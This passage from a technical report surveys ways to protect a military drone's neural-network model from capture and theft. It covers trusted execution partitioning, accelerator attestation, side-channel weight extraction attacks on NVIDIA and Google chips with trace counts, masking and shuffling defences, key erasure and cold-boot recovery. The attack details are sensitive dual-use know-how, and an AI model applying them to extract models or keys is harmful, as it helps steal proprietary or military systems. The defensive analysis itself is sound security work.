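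The table shows how accurate the thief's copies were. The middle column covers one network that sorts pictures into ten classes. The last column gives accuracy relative to hiding the whole model, averaged over 20 combinations of network and data.

| Inside the TEE | Accuracy of the copy | Relative accuracy, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 19.9% | 1.00 |
| TEESlice's private parts | 31.4% | 1.32 |
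| Largest 1 per cent of weights | 89.9% | 3.85 |
| First four layers | 93.9% | 4.10 |
| A random fifth of the layers | 92.6% | 4.20 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.6% | 4.27 |
| Non-linear steps, with the other weights disguised | 91.6% | 4.56 |
| Nothing | 95.9% | 4.57 |

The split that disguised its exposed weights gave the weakest protection, because the thief could recover 95 per cent of them by comparing them with the public model. Hiding more of the network would help, but Li and colleagues estimate that the earlier splits would need to run between 46 and 97 per cent of the computation inside the TEE to match full protection. The amount needed also differed between networks and datasets, so a developer would have to repeat the tests for every new model. These results strengthen the case against SEAL, which encrypts only the weights it rates as important.

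### Separating public and private weights before training

The earlier designs trained the model first and then looked for its secret parts. By then, what the network had learned from private data had spread through all its layers. TEESlice separates the two before training:

1. The developer takes a public model and leaves its weights unchanged.
2. The developer adds small extra pieces, called slices, between its layers and trains only these on private data.
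3. A program removes the slices that contribute least and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays above a set limit.
4. On the device, the slices run inside the TEE and most of the public model runs on the GPU.

An attacker who reads the weights on the GPU gets only weights that are already public. On average, only 3.4 per cent of the computation had to run inside the TEE, and most networks were about as accurate as before. The average relative accuracy of 1.32 suggests that a little information still leaked, although a separate test with up to 30,000 queries found no significant difference from hiding the whole model.

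On the desktop computer, TEESlice processed between 40 and 86 images a second, enough for the drone's camera. The GPU's work took only 3 per cent of the processing time. The slices, the non-linear steps and moving data in and out of the TEE took the rest. The protected part used 32 to 64 MB of memory, which is more than many trusted applications can have. A drone's processor would also be slower than a desktop's, so the method may not reach 30 frames a second there. Li and colleagues excluded physical attacks because they might cost more than the model is worth, but that assumption is doubtful for a military detector.

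### Why Slalom leaves the weights visible

TEESlice borrows two techniques from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which lets a TEE offload its multiplications to an untrusted GPU. One technique checks the GPU's answers, and the other hides the inputs from it.

The check is *Freivalds' algorithm*. Suppose a layer has the weights W, with rows (1, 4) and (2, 5), and receives the input x = (2, 3). The correct output is xW = (8, 23). Beforehand, the TEE chooses secret random numbers, say s = (3, 1), and calculates Ws = (7, 11). When the GPU returns its output, the TEE multiplies it by s and compares the result with x times Ws:

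(8 × 3) + (23 × 1) = 47 and (2 × 7) + (3 × 11) = 47

If the GPU had returned (8, 24), the first sum would be 48 and the check would fail. If the TEE picks each secret number from N possible values, a wrong answer has at most a 1-in-N chance of passing. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the check takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

To hide an input, the TEE adds a random mask to it. If the input is 5, the mask is 100 and the weight is 3, the GPU receives 105 and returns 315. The TEE subtracts 300, which it calculated earlier, and gets 15. In practice the numbers wrap around at a large prime, so a masked input looks completely random.

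The GPU still has to know W in order to multiply by it. This was acceptable for Slalom's purpose, since in a cloud service the operator often owns the model and the customer wants to keep the input private. Masking the weights in the same way would defeat the purpose of using a GPU. With an input mask r and a weight mask Q, the GPU would return

(x + r)(W + Q) = xW + xQ + rW + rQ

The TEE could prepare the last two terms in advance, but xQ depends on the new picture. Calculating xQ would generally take as much work as the original layer.

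Compared with running everything in SGX, Slalom was 6 to 20 times faster with checking alone and 4 to 11 times faster with masks as well, while an unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster. Masks suit a server with idle periods better than a drone with a continuous video stream, because each mask can be used safely only once and preparing it takes as much computation as the layer it protects. If every frame needed 10 MB of prepared values, an hour's flight would need about a terabyte. TEESlice has the same problem, and its reported speeds exclude the preparation, which is counted as work done beforehand.

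The check alone could still be useful on the drone. The TEE calculates Ws from the genuine weights, so it would detect if the accelerator had used weights with flipped bits.

### Putting the whole accelerator inside the boundary

A third approach is to protect the accelerator itself, so that the whole model can run inside protected hardware. Data-centre GPUs already do this. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the protected mode of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs slows most language-model queries by less than 7 per cent. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting the data that the GPU and the processor exchange. But a Hopper GPU cost about $30,000 in 2024 and needs far more power than a small drone can supply.

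A design that trusts both the processor and the accelerator needs a TEE on each and a protected channel between them. GuardNN, Hua and colleagues' design from the previous section, avoids this by trusting only the accelerator. Software on the processor can control which layer the accelerator runs next, but no instruction makes it output secrets unencrypted. A compromised operating system could therefore make the accelerator produce wrong results but not reveal the weights. On a drone, however, the flight computer has to read the detections, so it must be trustworthy too.

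Keeping data secret also does not ensure that the accelerator runs the right job. A processor usually starts a job by writing the addresses of the inputs, weights and outputs into the accelerator's registers. Compromised software can change an address or resubmit an old job, and the accelerator will still run the job. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate in an FPGA that prevents this. A separate trusted board encrypts and authenticates each complete job with a sequence number. The gate releases the job only if all of it is genuine and its number is newer than the last job's.

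In tests with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked 14,700 others that had been altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds per job, or 3 per cent of the drone's time at 3,000 jobs a second. The gate does not protect the weights or the pictures in memory, so the drone would also need memory encryption. A security coprocessor like Lincoln Laboratory's could approve the jobs on the drone.

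### Attestation

A TEE is also useful for deciding whether a device should receive the model at all. *Attestation* is signed evidence from a device about which hardware, software and model it is running. *BOLT* outlines the usual procedure for accelerators. If the ground station acted as verifier, the drone would obtain its model key like this:

1. **Measure.** As the drone starts, its root of trust hashes each piece of software before running it.
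2. **Challenge.** The ground station sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with a recording of an old report.
3. **Sign.** The drone signs the hashes, the random number and its identity with a private key held in its hardware. It includes a fresh public key whose private half never leaves the TEE.
4. **Verify.** The ground station checks the signature, compares the hashes with a list of approved versions, and checks that nobody has reported the drone lost.
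5. **Release.** The ground station encrypts the model key with the fresh public key, so that only the TEE that produced the report can decrypt it.

The scheme relies on the signing key staying secret. The attacks on server memory described earlier stole such keys and used them to make unprotected machines look genuine.

A report about the processor does not cover an accelerator attached to it. The hashes cover software that the processor loaded, but the accelerator may have its own firmware or bitstream. An enemy in the supply chain could replace the accelerator board with one that copies every weight it receives. The processor's report would still be correct, so the ground station would release the key. To prevent this, the accelerator has to sign its own report, and the verifier needs proof that the two chips are connected. Hua and colleagues noted that the AMD FPGAs they used could not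 yet securely attest their bitstream, so their prototype could not provide such proof.

GuardNN goes further than a start-up report by signing hashes of the input, weights, instructions and output. The signature links each detection to a specific model, but the owner finds out about tampering only after the accelerator has run.

A measurement also describes software only at the moment it is taken. Suppose the drone passes attestation at 9:00 and a malicious file exploits its navigation program at 9:20. The program's recorded hash, taken when it was loaded, still matches the approved one. Measuring again may not help, because an attack can change a program's data and behaviour without changing its stored code. Attestation also doesn't reveal who has the drone. If an enemy captures it with its software intact, it will still produce a valid report.

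### A drone that cannot reach its verifier

Radio jamming can cut the drone off from the ground station, and then nobody can verify its attestation report. The designer has to decide in advance whether the drone should refuse to run the detector or run it unverified. Vandenberghe and colleagues chose to run it unverified, because attestation does not suit devices that start without a connection. Their module derives the model key from a secret in its fuses and works entirely offline.

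| Event | Verifier releases the key at each start | Key is on board |
|---|---|---|
| Motors cause a voltage dip and the drone restarts while jammed | No detector for the rest of the flight | Detector works again |
| Enemy charges a dead drone and switches it on | Model stays encrypted | Drone decrypts its model |
| Unapproved software is on board before take-off | Verifier withholds the key | Only the drone's own checks can stop it |
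| Enemy nets the drone while it is running | Model is already decrypted | Model is already decrypted |

For most flights, the drone can attest before take-off over a cable, which no one can jam, and keep the model key only in working memory. Jamming then matters only if the drone restarts in the air and loses the key. A missile could do the same through its connection to the launching aircraft.

To run the model again after a restart, the drone could store an encrypted copy of the key that expires after two hours. The drone would then need a clock that an enemy cannot set back, and anyone who recovered the drone within those two hours could run the model too. A safer fallback might be a second, less capable detector based on a public model, with its own key on board. After a restart, the drone would still recognise ordinary lorries, while the more sensitive model stayed encrypted.

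An unattended ground sensor is a harder case. If it restarts whenever its solar panel recovers from a cloudy week, it will be useless when it can't reach a verifier. Its owner may have to store the key on the sensor and accept that a thief can run the model, and should then avoid putting a valuable model on it.

### What embedded modules provide

Vandenberghe and colleagues built their system with features that NVIDIA provides for the Jetson AGX Orin. Their account shows how much work remains for the *integrator*, the company that builds the module into a drone.

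| Purpose | Available on the module | Left to the integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Start-up code in read-only memory; fuses for keys | Creating the keys, burning the fuses, signing the software |
| Isolation | TrustZone and NVIDIA's version of OP-TEE | Writing a trusted application and fitting it into secure memory |
| Model key | Fuses that only the secure world can read; hardware for deriving keys | Choosing the secret, encrypting the model, keeping the factory process secure |
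| Fast inference | A GPU, which their trusted application could not use | Protecting the weights once they leave the secure world |

The last row matters most for a drone. An integrator can decrypt the model inside TrustZone, but the model will probably need the GPU to reach 30 frames a second, and its weights would then pass through drivers that run in the normal world. An attacker who controls Linux may be able to read them there. The features in the first three rows protect nothing until the integrator uses them. The computer module in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, even if it had these features.

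FPGA modules give the integrator more control over how the accelerator is connected. El-Hadedy cites a design for AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ in which only software in TrustZone's secure world can operate the accelerator or change its circuit. This prevents a compromised Linux system from controlling the accelerator, but the weights in external memory still need encryption. El-Hadedy also warns that TrustZone has known weaknesses where it connects to the programmable logic, so the integrator has to test that connection on the actual chip.

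## Leakage through power use and electromagnetic emissions

Memory encryption and isolation hide the drone's weights until the accelerator multiplies by them. The chip then handles the unencrypted values, and its power use depends slightly on them. An enemy with a probe near the chip may be able to work out the weights, or the keys that protect them, without reading any memory. Engineers call an unintended leak of information through power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing a *side channel*. Eavesdroppers have exploited electromagnetic emissions since the Second World War, according to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), and researchers began publishing attacks on smart cards in the 1990s.

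Computing on encrypted data does not necessarily prevent this leakage. Some cryptographic methods let a chip process a customer's picture without decrypting it. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, warned that someone who measures such a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions could still extract the model's weights. The picture would stay encrypted and the output would be correct, but the chip may be multiplying by unencrypted weights.

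### How power use reveals a number

A digital circuit uses energy when its bits change. If a register, a small storage location in the processor, goes from 00000 to 01111, four bits flip and the chip draws slightly more current than if only one had flipped. The number of flipped bits is the *Hamming distance* between the old and new values.

Suppose an attacker knows that a weight is either 3 or 5, and that the chip multiplies it by a known input and writes the product into a register that held zero.

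| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Bits flipped | Product if the weight is 5 | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 = 00011 | 2 | 5 = 00101 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 = 01001 | 2 | 15 = 01111 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 = 01111 | 4 | 25 = 11001 | 3 |

If the chip uses little power for inputs 1 and 3 and more for input 5, the weight is 3. In a real attack, a program predicts the power use for each of the 256 possible values of a one-byte weight and picks the value whose predictions best match the measurements. The attacker can then calculate the running sum up to that point and move on to the next weight.

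The rest of the chip also uses power, so a single recording, called a *trace*, is mostly noise. Averaging traces reduces the noise, but slowly. If one flipped bit changes the reading by 1 unit and the noise is 100 units, averaging 10,000 traces reduces the noise to 1 unit, and averaging a million reduces it to 0.1. The reconnaissance drone analyses 30 frames a second, so an enemy who keeps it running on a workbench can record 2.6 million traces a day.

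An observer learns less from timing. Lee and colleagues point out that accelerators' dedicated circuits finish each operation in a fixed number of cycles, so timing mostly shows how long a whole layer takes.

### Keys are the easiest target

An attacker can extract an AES key one byte at a time by testing the 256 possible values of each byte, so a 32-byte key takes about 8,000 guesses instead of 2^256. AES also scrambles its data so thoroughly that a wrong guess soon produces wrong predictions. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated a noise-free attack on AES and recovered the complete key from fewer than ten traces.

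The drone's memory encryption engine uses its key 1.56 million times per frame to encrypt addresses and version numbers that are largely predictable, which gives an attacker plenty to measure. Anyone who extracts this key can decrypt the whole model from the bus, even if the multipliers leak nothing. Key rolling, which AMD uses for bitstreams, would help little here, because even a key that changed every frame would be used 1.56 million times. The engine therefore needs its own protection against leakage. This should be practical because the engine is small. If protection made it use five times as much power, its consumption would rise from about 8 to 40 milliwatts.

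### Reading the architecture of a model

A model's architecture is the type, size and arrangement of its layers. Each layer produces a characteristic pattern of activity, which an attacker can recognise from very few traces. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the architectures of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator whose internal design is secret. They removed its cooling parts and measured its electromagnetic emissions from close by.

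The researchers worked through the unknown model one layer at a time. For each layer, they ran about 5,500 configurations on the device, kept the one whose emissions best matched the unknown model's, and moved on to the next layer. Trying every combination for just two layers would have taken around 25 million tests. Their method needed one trace per configuration and about three hours per layer, so an object detector with 104 layers would take 13 days. Across 18 widely used models, it got 99.91 per cent of the layer settings right on average. In one of the few errors, it found 963 outputs in a layer that had 965.

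TPUXtract recovers a model's architecture but not its weights. An attacker has to know the architecture before extracting the weights. The attack requires running other models on the device, which secure boot should prevent on a captured drone. The enemy could buy the same accelerator and record the comparison traces on that, although traces from two chips may match less closely.

### Extracting weights from NVIDIA modules

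In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues extracted weights from NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, which are related to the module in the Vector drone. They used a module identical to the target to learn when the chip handles each weight. Both the chip's surface and nearby parts of the power supply leaked usable signals.

An accelerator does many multiplications at once, which may obscure the individual values, and Lee and colleagues note that observers of such chips often get only coarse information. However, neural networks multiply the same weight by many inputs, and *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) exploits this. It attacks the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, matrix-multiplication circuits that BarraCUDA had not covered. A single instruction there multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs, and Kraken adds up the bit flips it predicts for all 16.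 Combining several such moments in each trace reduced the number of traces needed for one weight to about 10,000.

| Attack | Chip | Access | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUXtract, by Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | Cooling removed; attacker runs other models on the device | One per configuration tested | 99.91 per cent of layer settings; no weights |
| BarraCUDA, by Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano | Heat sink removed; identical module; known inputs | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters of 16 bits from two layers |
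| BarraCUDA, by Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | The same, with chosen inputs | Up to 3 million | 316 parameters from one layer with 8-bit weights |
| Kraken, by Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | Probe close to the exposed chip; chosen inputs | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 weights of 8 bits in one layer |

All of these attacks fit profile A3 because none required cutting open a chip's package. In a separate experiment, the Kraken team used an antenna on a desktop graphics card to detect emissions that varied with a language model's weights. Some leakage was measurable a metre away through glass. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an attack that recovers a model's input images from an Edge TPU's emissions.

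The drone's model has 25 million weights, far more than anyone has extracted in this way. BarraCUDA's analysis took about five minutes per 8-bit weight. At that rate, the full model would take roughly 240 years on one processor, or three months on a thousand. In deeper layers of an 8-bit network, each observable sum depends on four weights, which gives 4.3 billion combinations to test. An attacker could avoid testing them all by choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero, but nobody has shown that this works deep inside a network.

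### Why a complete copy is difficult

Qaiss and colleagues, who include three members of the BarraCUDA team, found that trained weights are much harder to extract than the random weights BarraCUDA had targeted. In a simulation with about as much noise as BarraCUDA's measurements, an attacker who already knew the correct value of everything calculated before each weight could use 12.24 million traces to recover 86 per cent of a first layer's random weights exactly. With trained weights and without that knowledge, the attacker recovered 33.9 per cent of the first layer and 1.74 per cent of the second from the same number of traces.

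Weights in deeper layers are harder to recover because a network discards information as it works towards an answer. The inputs to those layers vary less, so the attacker has less to compare. Rounding can also make different weights indistinguishable. The 16-bit numbers in these tests are about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16, so if the running sum is 8.5 and the next product is 0.003, the result is still 8.5. A weight that gives a product of 0.002 leaves the same sum, and no number of traces will tell the two weights apart.

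An attacker can copy a network without recovering every weight exactly. Without noise, 5,000 traces were enough to copy an eight-layer network with no loss of accuracy, although even 150,000 did not reveal all its weights. Copying an 11-layer network equally well took 20,000 traces, and 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network, whose analysis cost more than $5,000. Even a little noise raised the requirement for the smallest network to about 200,000 traces. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet recovered a complete, realistic model under realistic conditions.

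These results are only partly reassuring for the drone. Its weights are one-byte integers, which may be easier to extract because integer sums avoid this rounding problem. A partial theft is also useful to an attacker. When Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered early layers and retrained the rest, they needed less training data than training from scratch would, and misleading pictures designed on the copy worked better against the original.

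After BarraCUDA, NVIDIA advised preventing physical access, which the owner of a lost drone cannot do. A start-up code at least prevents measurements on a drone that was off when the enemy found it. If the drone is captured while running, its owner can still limit the number of traces by having its authorisation expire. If it expires after two hours, an enemy recording 30 frames a second gets 216,000 traces, which is within the range Kraken needed but far below BarraCUDA's 3 million. However, an enemy who captures several drones with the same model can combine their traces.

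### Masking

*Masking* splits a secret value into random shares so that no single share reveals it. For a weight w, the chip picks a random number w₁ and then chooses w₂ so that

w = w₁ + w₂

The numbers wrap around at 256, as they do in one-byte arithmetic. A weight of 5 might be split into shares of 200 and 61, whose sum, 261, wraps around to 5. The next time, the shares might be 17 and 244. An observer who sees only one share sees a random number.

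A linear layer can work on each share separately, because wx = w₁x + w₂x. With an input of 3, the first share gives 600, which wraps around to 88, and the second gives 183. Their sum is 271, which wraps around to 15, the correct answer for 5 × 3.

Processing each share separately does not work for the activation function, the simple function that follows each layer. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the two shares of a result are 7 and −9, ignoring wrap-around. They add up to −2, so ReLU should give 0. Applying ReLU to each share instead gives 7 and 0, which add up to 7. The chip needs the sign of the sum, but adding the shares would expose the secret.

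Designers solve this with a circuit that works out the sign from masked bits. For two masked bits a = a₁ ⊕ a₂ and b = b₁ ⊕ b₂, a single AND operation becomes four:

ab = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

With three shares, one AND operation becomes nine. The circuit usually also needs new random bits to keep the partial results from revealing anything. Masking a layer's inputs as well as its weights also adds multiplications, because (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) contains four products. As with memory encryption, protecting only the weights is not enough. Oesch and colleagues stress that masking must also cover activation functions and memory transfers.

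Each additional share makes the attacker's job much harder. Represent a secret bit as a signal of +1 or −1, and suppose the noise in each measurement is σ. Without masking, averaging about σ² traces reduces the noise to the size of the signal. With two shares, the secret signal is the product of the two share signals, so the attacker has to multiply two noisy readings. This also multiplies their noise, giving σ², and the attacker needs about σ⁴ traces. With d shares, the number is about σ^(2d):

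| Noise | No masking | Two shares | Three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| σ = 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Masking therefore works well only on a noisy chip. The calculation also requires the shares to leak separately. If a chip overwrites a₁ with a₂ in the same register, the register flips exactly when the two bits differ, which reveals a₁ ⊕ a₂, the secret itself. One register reused this way can remove the protection even if the design masks every value correctly.

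### What masked accelerators cost

Oesch and colleagues cite masked neural network designs by Dubey and colleagues with an area-delay overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times, meaning that masking multiplies the product of circuit size and processing time by that factor. If the drone's accelerator stayed the same size and only became slower, it would analyse about six frames a second instead of 30.

ModuloNET, which Oesch and colleagues also cite, reduces the overhead of masking by designing the network and its masking together. Additive shares need arithmetic that wraps around, which ordinary networks are not built for, so ModuloNET adapts the network's arithmetic to suit the masks. It uses binarized networks, whose weights have only two possible values and which are often less accurate. ModuloNET is therefore more plausible for a simple sensor than for a detector that has to find vehicles under netting.

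MIT News' *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing* describes a protected accelerator chip that a team from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab built and presented in 2024. The chip calculates inside its memory and splits data into random pieces, which it never uses all together in one operation. A zero might become the bits 1, 0 and 1, which XOR combines back into 0. Generating new random bits for the millions of operations the chip performs at once would have taken too much computing, so the team simplified the calculations. The chip also encrypts the model in external memory with a lightweight cipher and derives the key from a PUF made of its own memory cells.

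The designers attacked the chip themselves to test it. They needed about 5,000 samples to steal information from an unprotected chip, but millions of attempts on the protected one revealed neither data nor any part of the model. This is a real improvement, but the BarraCUDA team collected traces from one device for ten days, and a military laboratory could continue for months. According to MIT News, the protection did not affect accuracy and slowed the device only slightly, but it made the chip larger, more expensive and less energy-efficient. The article gives no figures for these overheads. To comply with CNSA 2.0, an American weapon would also need AES-256 instead of the lightweight cipher, which would increase the overheads.

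### Shuffling and other cheaper measures

*Hiding* makes a chip's activity harder to interpret without splitting the secret values. The simplest form is *shuffling*, which randomizes the order of operations. If a chip does 64 multiplications in random order, a given weight appears at a given moment in one trace out of 64. The signal at that moment is 64 times weaker, so the attacker needs 64², or 4,096, times as many traces. An attacker can instead add up the readings from all 64 moments. The sum always includes the weight's signal, with eight times the noise, so the attacker needs only 64 times as many traces.

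An attacker can recover the shuffled order from side-channel traces, according to Oesch and colleagues, who cite BlackJack, a 2023 design that shuffles in hardware, and a 2025 study of Fisher–Yates shuffling, the standard way to put a list in random order. The attacker can then sort the measurements back into their original order, which defeats the protection. The random-number generator and the circuit that schedules the operations therefore need as much protection as the weights.

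Many accelerators cannot shuffle their operations. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) explain that shuffling assumes a chip that runs operations one at a time, while the Edge TPU runs many at once and has no instructions for masking. They instead trained several versions of each layer, each compatible with every version of the next, and had the device pick versions at random for each image.

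Leakage was measured with a statistical score of how clearly traces of one fixed input differ from traces of random inputs. Anything above 4.5 counts as leakage. In a small network, using two versions of each layer reduced the second layer's score from 312 to 101, but the first layer's only from 155 to 152. With eight very different versions, most of the second layer's readings fell below 4.5, while the first layer still reached 42. However, the eight-version test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, and the score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a score of 4.5 would become about 10 with 100,000 traces. The score also does not measure how many traces an attacker would need to extract the weights.

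The protected networks ran 2.6 to 5.6 times slower. An image classifier with only its first two layers protected slowed from processing 51 pictures a second to 16, too slow for the drone's camera. The method's main advantage is that it works on chips already in service.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues suggest a measure for 16-bit weights that adds almost no overhead. Each neuron adds a constant, called its bias, to its sum. If the chip starts the sum with the bias instead of zero, an attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which gives 4.3 billion combinations instead of 65,536. This does not work for the drone's 8-bit weights, because networks with 8-bit weights store biases in a different format. To hide the architecture, a designer can insert meaningless operations at random moments, which makes it harder to match a layer to a known pattern. Each of these measures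 needs testing against attackers who know about it. *Double Strike* (2026), for instance, breaks countermeasures that rely on approximate calculation.

### Re-randomizing the weights

A device can also change its weights without changing the network's answers. Take a hidden layer with ReLU, followed by an output layer:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), z = Vh + c

Oesch and colleagues describe replacing the weights and biases with

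W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

P reorders the neurons, and D multiplies each one by a positive number. Pᵀ and D⁻¹ undo both changes in the next layer. The constant c stays the same.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the input is (2, 1). The device swaps the neurons, doubles the one that is now first and halves the other. With c = 0, the calculation looks like this:

| | Original | Transformed |
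|---|---|---|
| Weights W of the two neurons | (1, 2) and (3, −1) | (6, −2) and (0.5, 1) |
| Biases b | 0 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Hidden values h | 4 and 6 | 12 and 2 |
| Output weights V | 4 and 2 | 1 and 8 |
| Output z | 16 + 12 = 28 | 12 + 16 = 28 |

ReLU preserves the scaling because doubling a number before or after the function gives the same result, which is zero if the number is negative. If the device chooses a new order and new factors for every picture, an attacker can no longer simply average traces of the same weight.

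This is weaker than masking because the new weights still resemble the old ones. The neuron's weights changed from (3, −1) to (6, −2), keeping the same signs and ratio. A masked share, by contrast, is random whatever the weight is. An attacker who recovers one complete set of transformed weights also has a working copy of the detector.

Changing the weights only at start-up helps little, since an enemy can leave the drone running and record millions of traces of the same version. Changing them for every frame would add 750 megabytes per second of writes to the drone's memory bus, as much traffic as reading the weights already creates. The memory encryption engine would also need a new version number each time, instead of the constant that keeps the overhead of protecting weights so low.

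The outputs are identical only in exact arithmetic. A one-byte weight can be at most 127, so doubling a weight of 100 overflows. Halving a weight of 3 gives 1.5, which the chip has to round. Many 8-bit networks store a separate scale factor for each neuron. The device could change that factor without rounding the weights, but then the bytes that enter the multipliers would stay the same and leak as before. Reordering whole-number weights causes no such errors, but reordering floating-point weights can change the last digits of a sum because the numbers are added in a different order.

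Scaling does not work with some activation functions. ReLU6, which is common in networks for small devices, caps values at 6. If a hidden value of 4 is doubled to 8, ReLU6 reduces it to 6, and the next layer halves that to 3 instead of recovering the original 4. The developer would have to use only reordering in these layers or train the detector with ordinary ReLU from the start.

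## Tamper detection, key erasure and induced faults

Masking and shuffling slow down an enemy who is measuring a running drone on a workbench. The drone can also try to detect the attack and erase its keys in time. Engineers distinguish four properties. *Tamper resistance* makes a device hard to open, for instance by embedding its chips in resin. *Tamper evidence* leaves visible traces, such as a broken seal. *Tamper detection* uses sensors to notice an attack, and *tamper response* is what the device does when those sensors trigger.

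Tamper evidence is useless on a drone that never comes back. It is more useful on a ground sensor that a technician visits twice a year, or on a computer module that someone may have opened on its way from the factory. To protect equipment that might be captured, the designer has to rely on tamper resistance, detection and response.

### What the sensors measure

According to Vai and colleagues, the most popular protection is a strong enclosure with electronic sensors. One common sensor is a mesh of thin conductive tracks that surrounds the circuit and carries a small current. A drill that breaks a track or connects two of them changes the mesh's resistance, which triggers an alarm. Other sensors are on the circuit board or inside the chip.

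| Sensor | Attack it may detect | Harmless cause of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure mesh | Drilling or cutting | A track cracked by vibration |
| Voltage monitor | Brief disturbances of the supply | Motors starting |
| Clock monitor | Extra or shortened clock cycles | A faulty oscillator |
| Temperature sensor | Chilling the memory | A winter night |
| Light sensor | Opening the case or the chip's package | A hard landing that splits the case |

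Alarm thresholds are difficult to choose. A temperature sensor set to trigger at −20 °C would catch many attempts to chill the memory, but it would also disable drones in an Arctic winter. The rate of cooling may be a better signal, because weather rarely cools a chip by 40 degrees in a minute.

An antenna that picks up a chip's emissions may not trigger any of these sensors. To stop such measurements, the drone has to detect an earlier step in the attack, such as opening the case or removing the heat sink.

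### Erasing a key

*Zeroization* is the deliberate erasure of keys, which makes the data they encrypted unreadable. A chip that overwrites four bytes per cycle at 500 MHz can erase a 32-byte key in 16 nanoseconds. Overwriting 64 gigabytes of recordings at 500 megabytes per second would take over two minutes, long enough for an enemy to remove the battery.

The chip has to erase every copy of the key, including the 240 bytes of round keys that AES-256 derives from it. *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack* (2021) describes how to use the redundancy in these round keys to reconstruct the original key even when some bits in memory have decayed.

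Erasing a key from a storage chip may also achieve little. The drone's device key is in external storage, encrypted with a root key from the PUF. An enemy who copied the storage chip beforehand can restore the encrypted device key, and the PUF will produce the same root key at the next start. Zeroization therefore has to destroy something that an enemy cannot restore. The drone could keep part of the root key in battery-backed memory on the same chip as the PUF, or burn a fuse that permanently blocks access to the PUF.

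Erasing the model key does not affect weights that the drone has already decrypted. If they are in external memory as plaintext, the drone has to overwrite all 25 megabytes. If the accelerator encrypts its memory, erasing the memory key makes the weights unreadable almost instantly. Erasure does not protect anything that the enemy has already copied in readable form.

### What remains in memory without power

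*Memory remanence* is the persistence of data in memory after a power cut. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of a neural network an attacker can recover by exploiting it. The attack targeted a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, connected to Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial AI accelerator.

The weak point was the Raspberry Pi that hosted the accelerator stick. Intel's software could encrypt the model in storage, but the Pi had to decrypt it before sending it to the stick. The attackers recovered the model from the Pi's chilled memory, so they did not need to attack the stick. A drone's designer therefore has to account for every chip that handles the model in plaintext.

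At −30 °C, 99.96 per cent of the data survived, compared with 99 per cent at −20 °C and 62 per cent at −10 °C. In the −30 °C experiments, the attackers recovered the architecture every time and the weights with an error rate of 0.04 per cent. At that rate, about 10,000 of the drone's 25 million weights would be wrong. The stolen copies lost at most 0.5 per cent of the original's accuracy, and 97.7 per cent of the misleading pictures that worked on the original also worked on the copy. The equipment cost less than $10.

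Repeating the attack did not help much, because the same bits tended to decay each time. When Won and colleagues simulated the higher error rates reported in earlier studies, accuracy fell by up to 70 per cent. Retraining the damaged copies on the original model's answers brought the accuracy loss below 10 per cent in most tests, without the original training data.

These results show that an attacker can steal a network even when a few bits have decayed. But the networks were small and the host had little protection, so a modern military module might not fail in the same way. Clearing the memory at every start would have stopped this attack, although Won and colleagues warn that an advanced attacker might disable the clearing. Intel recommended a trusted execution environment, but many cheap host computers lack one, and it would also have to encrypt its memory.

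### Detection without a battery

A mesh or light sensor needs power even while the device is in storage. Ignoring the battery's own losses, a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery could run a missile's tamper monitor for about 11 years if the monitor draws 10 microamps, or a little over two years if it draws 50. A missile with a twenty-year service life would need its battery replaced at least once in either case.

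The designer has to choose between storing a key in battery-backed memory, where it is lost when the battery dies, and storing it in fuses, where it remains without a working alarm.

Lincoln Laboratory's optical coating avoids this choice because damage to the coating destroys the key, with no need for standby power or an erasure command. The coating would protect a drone that had lain in a field for a month as well as it did on the first day.

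Without published tests, it is unclear how small a hole could be and still change the key, whether a solvent could remove the coating cleanly, or how often twenty years of ageing would destroy a key without an attack. Electromagnetic emissions may also pass through a thin polymer layer, so the coating may not prevent the measurements described in the previous section.

The coating gives less protection once the drone is running, because the coprocessor has already derived the key and damage to the coating does not erase a copy in working memory. Vai and colleagues say the coprocessor can also confirm the board's identity during and after start-up. If a check fails, the coprocessor still has to erase the working keys itself, which requires power.

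### Making a chip compute wrongly

*Fault injection* is the active counterpart of side-channel measurement. The attacker makes a chip compute wrongly by disturbing its voltage, clock, light exposure or memory. For example, a brief drop in voltage may cause a processor to skip the instruction that would have rejected unsigned software, so that the device runs the software.

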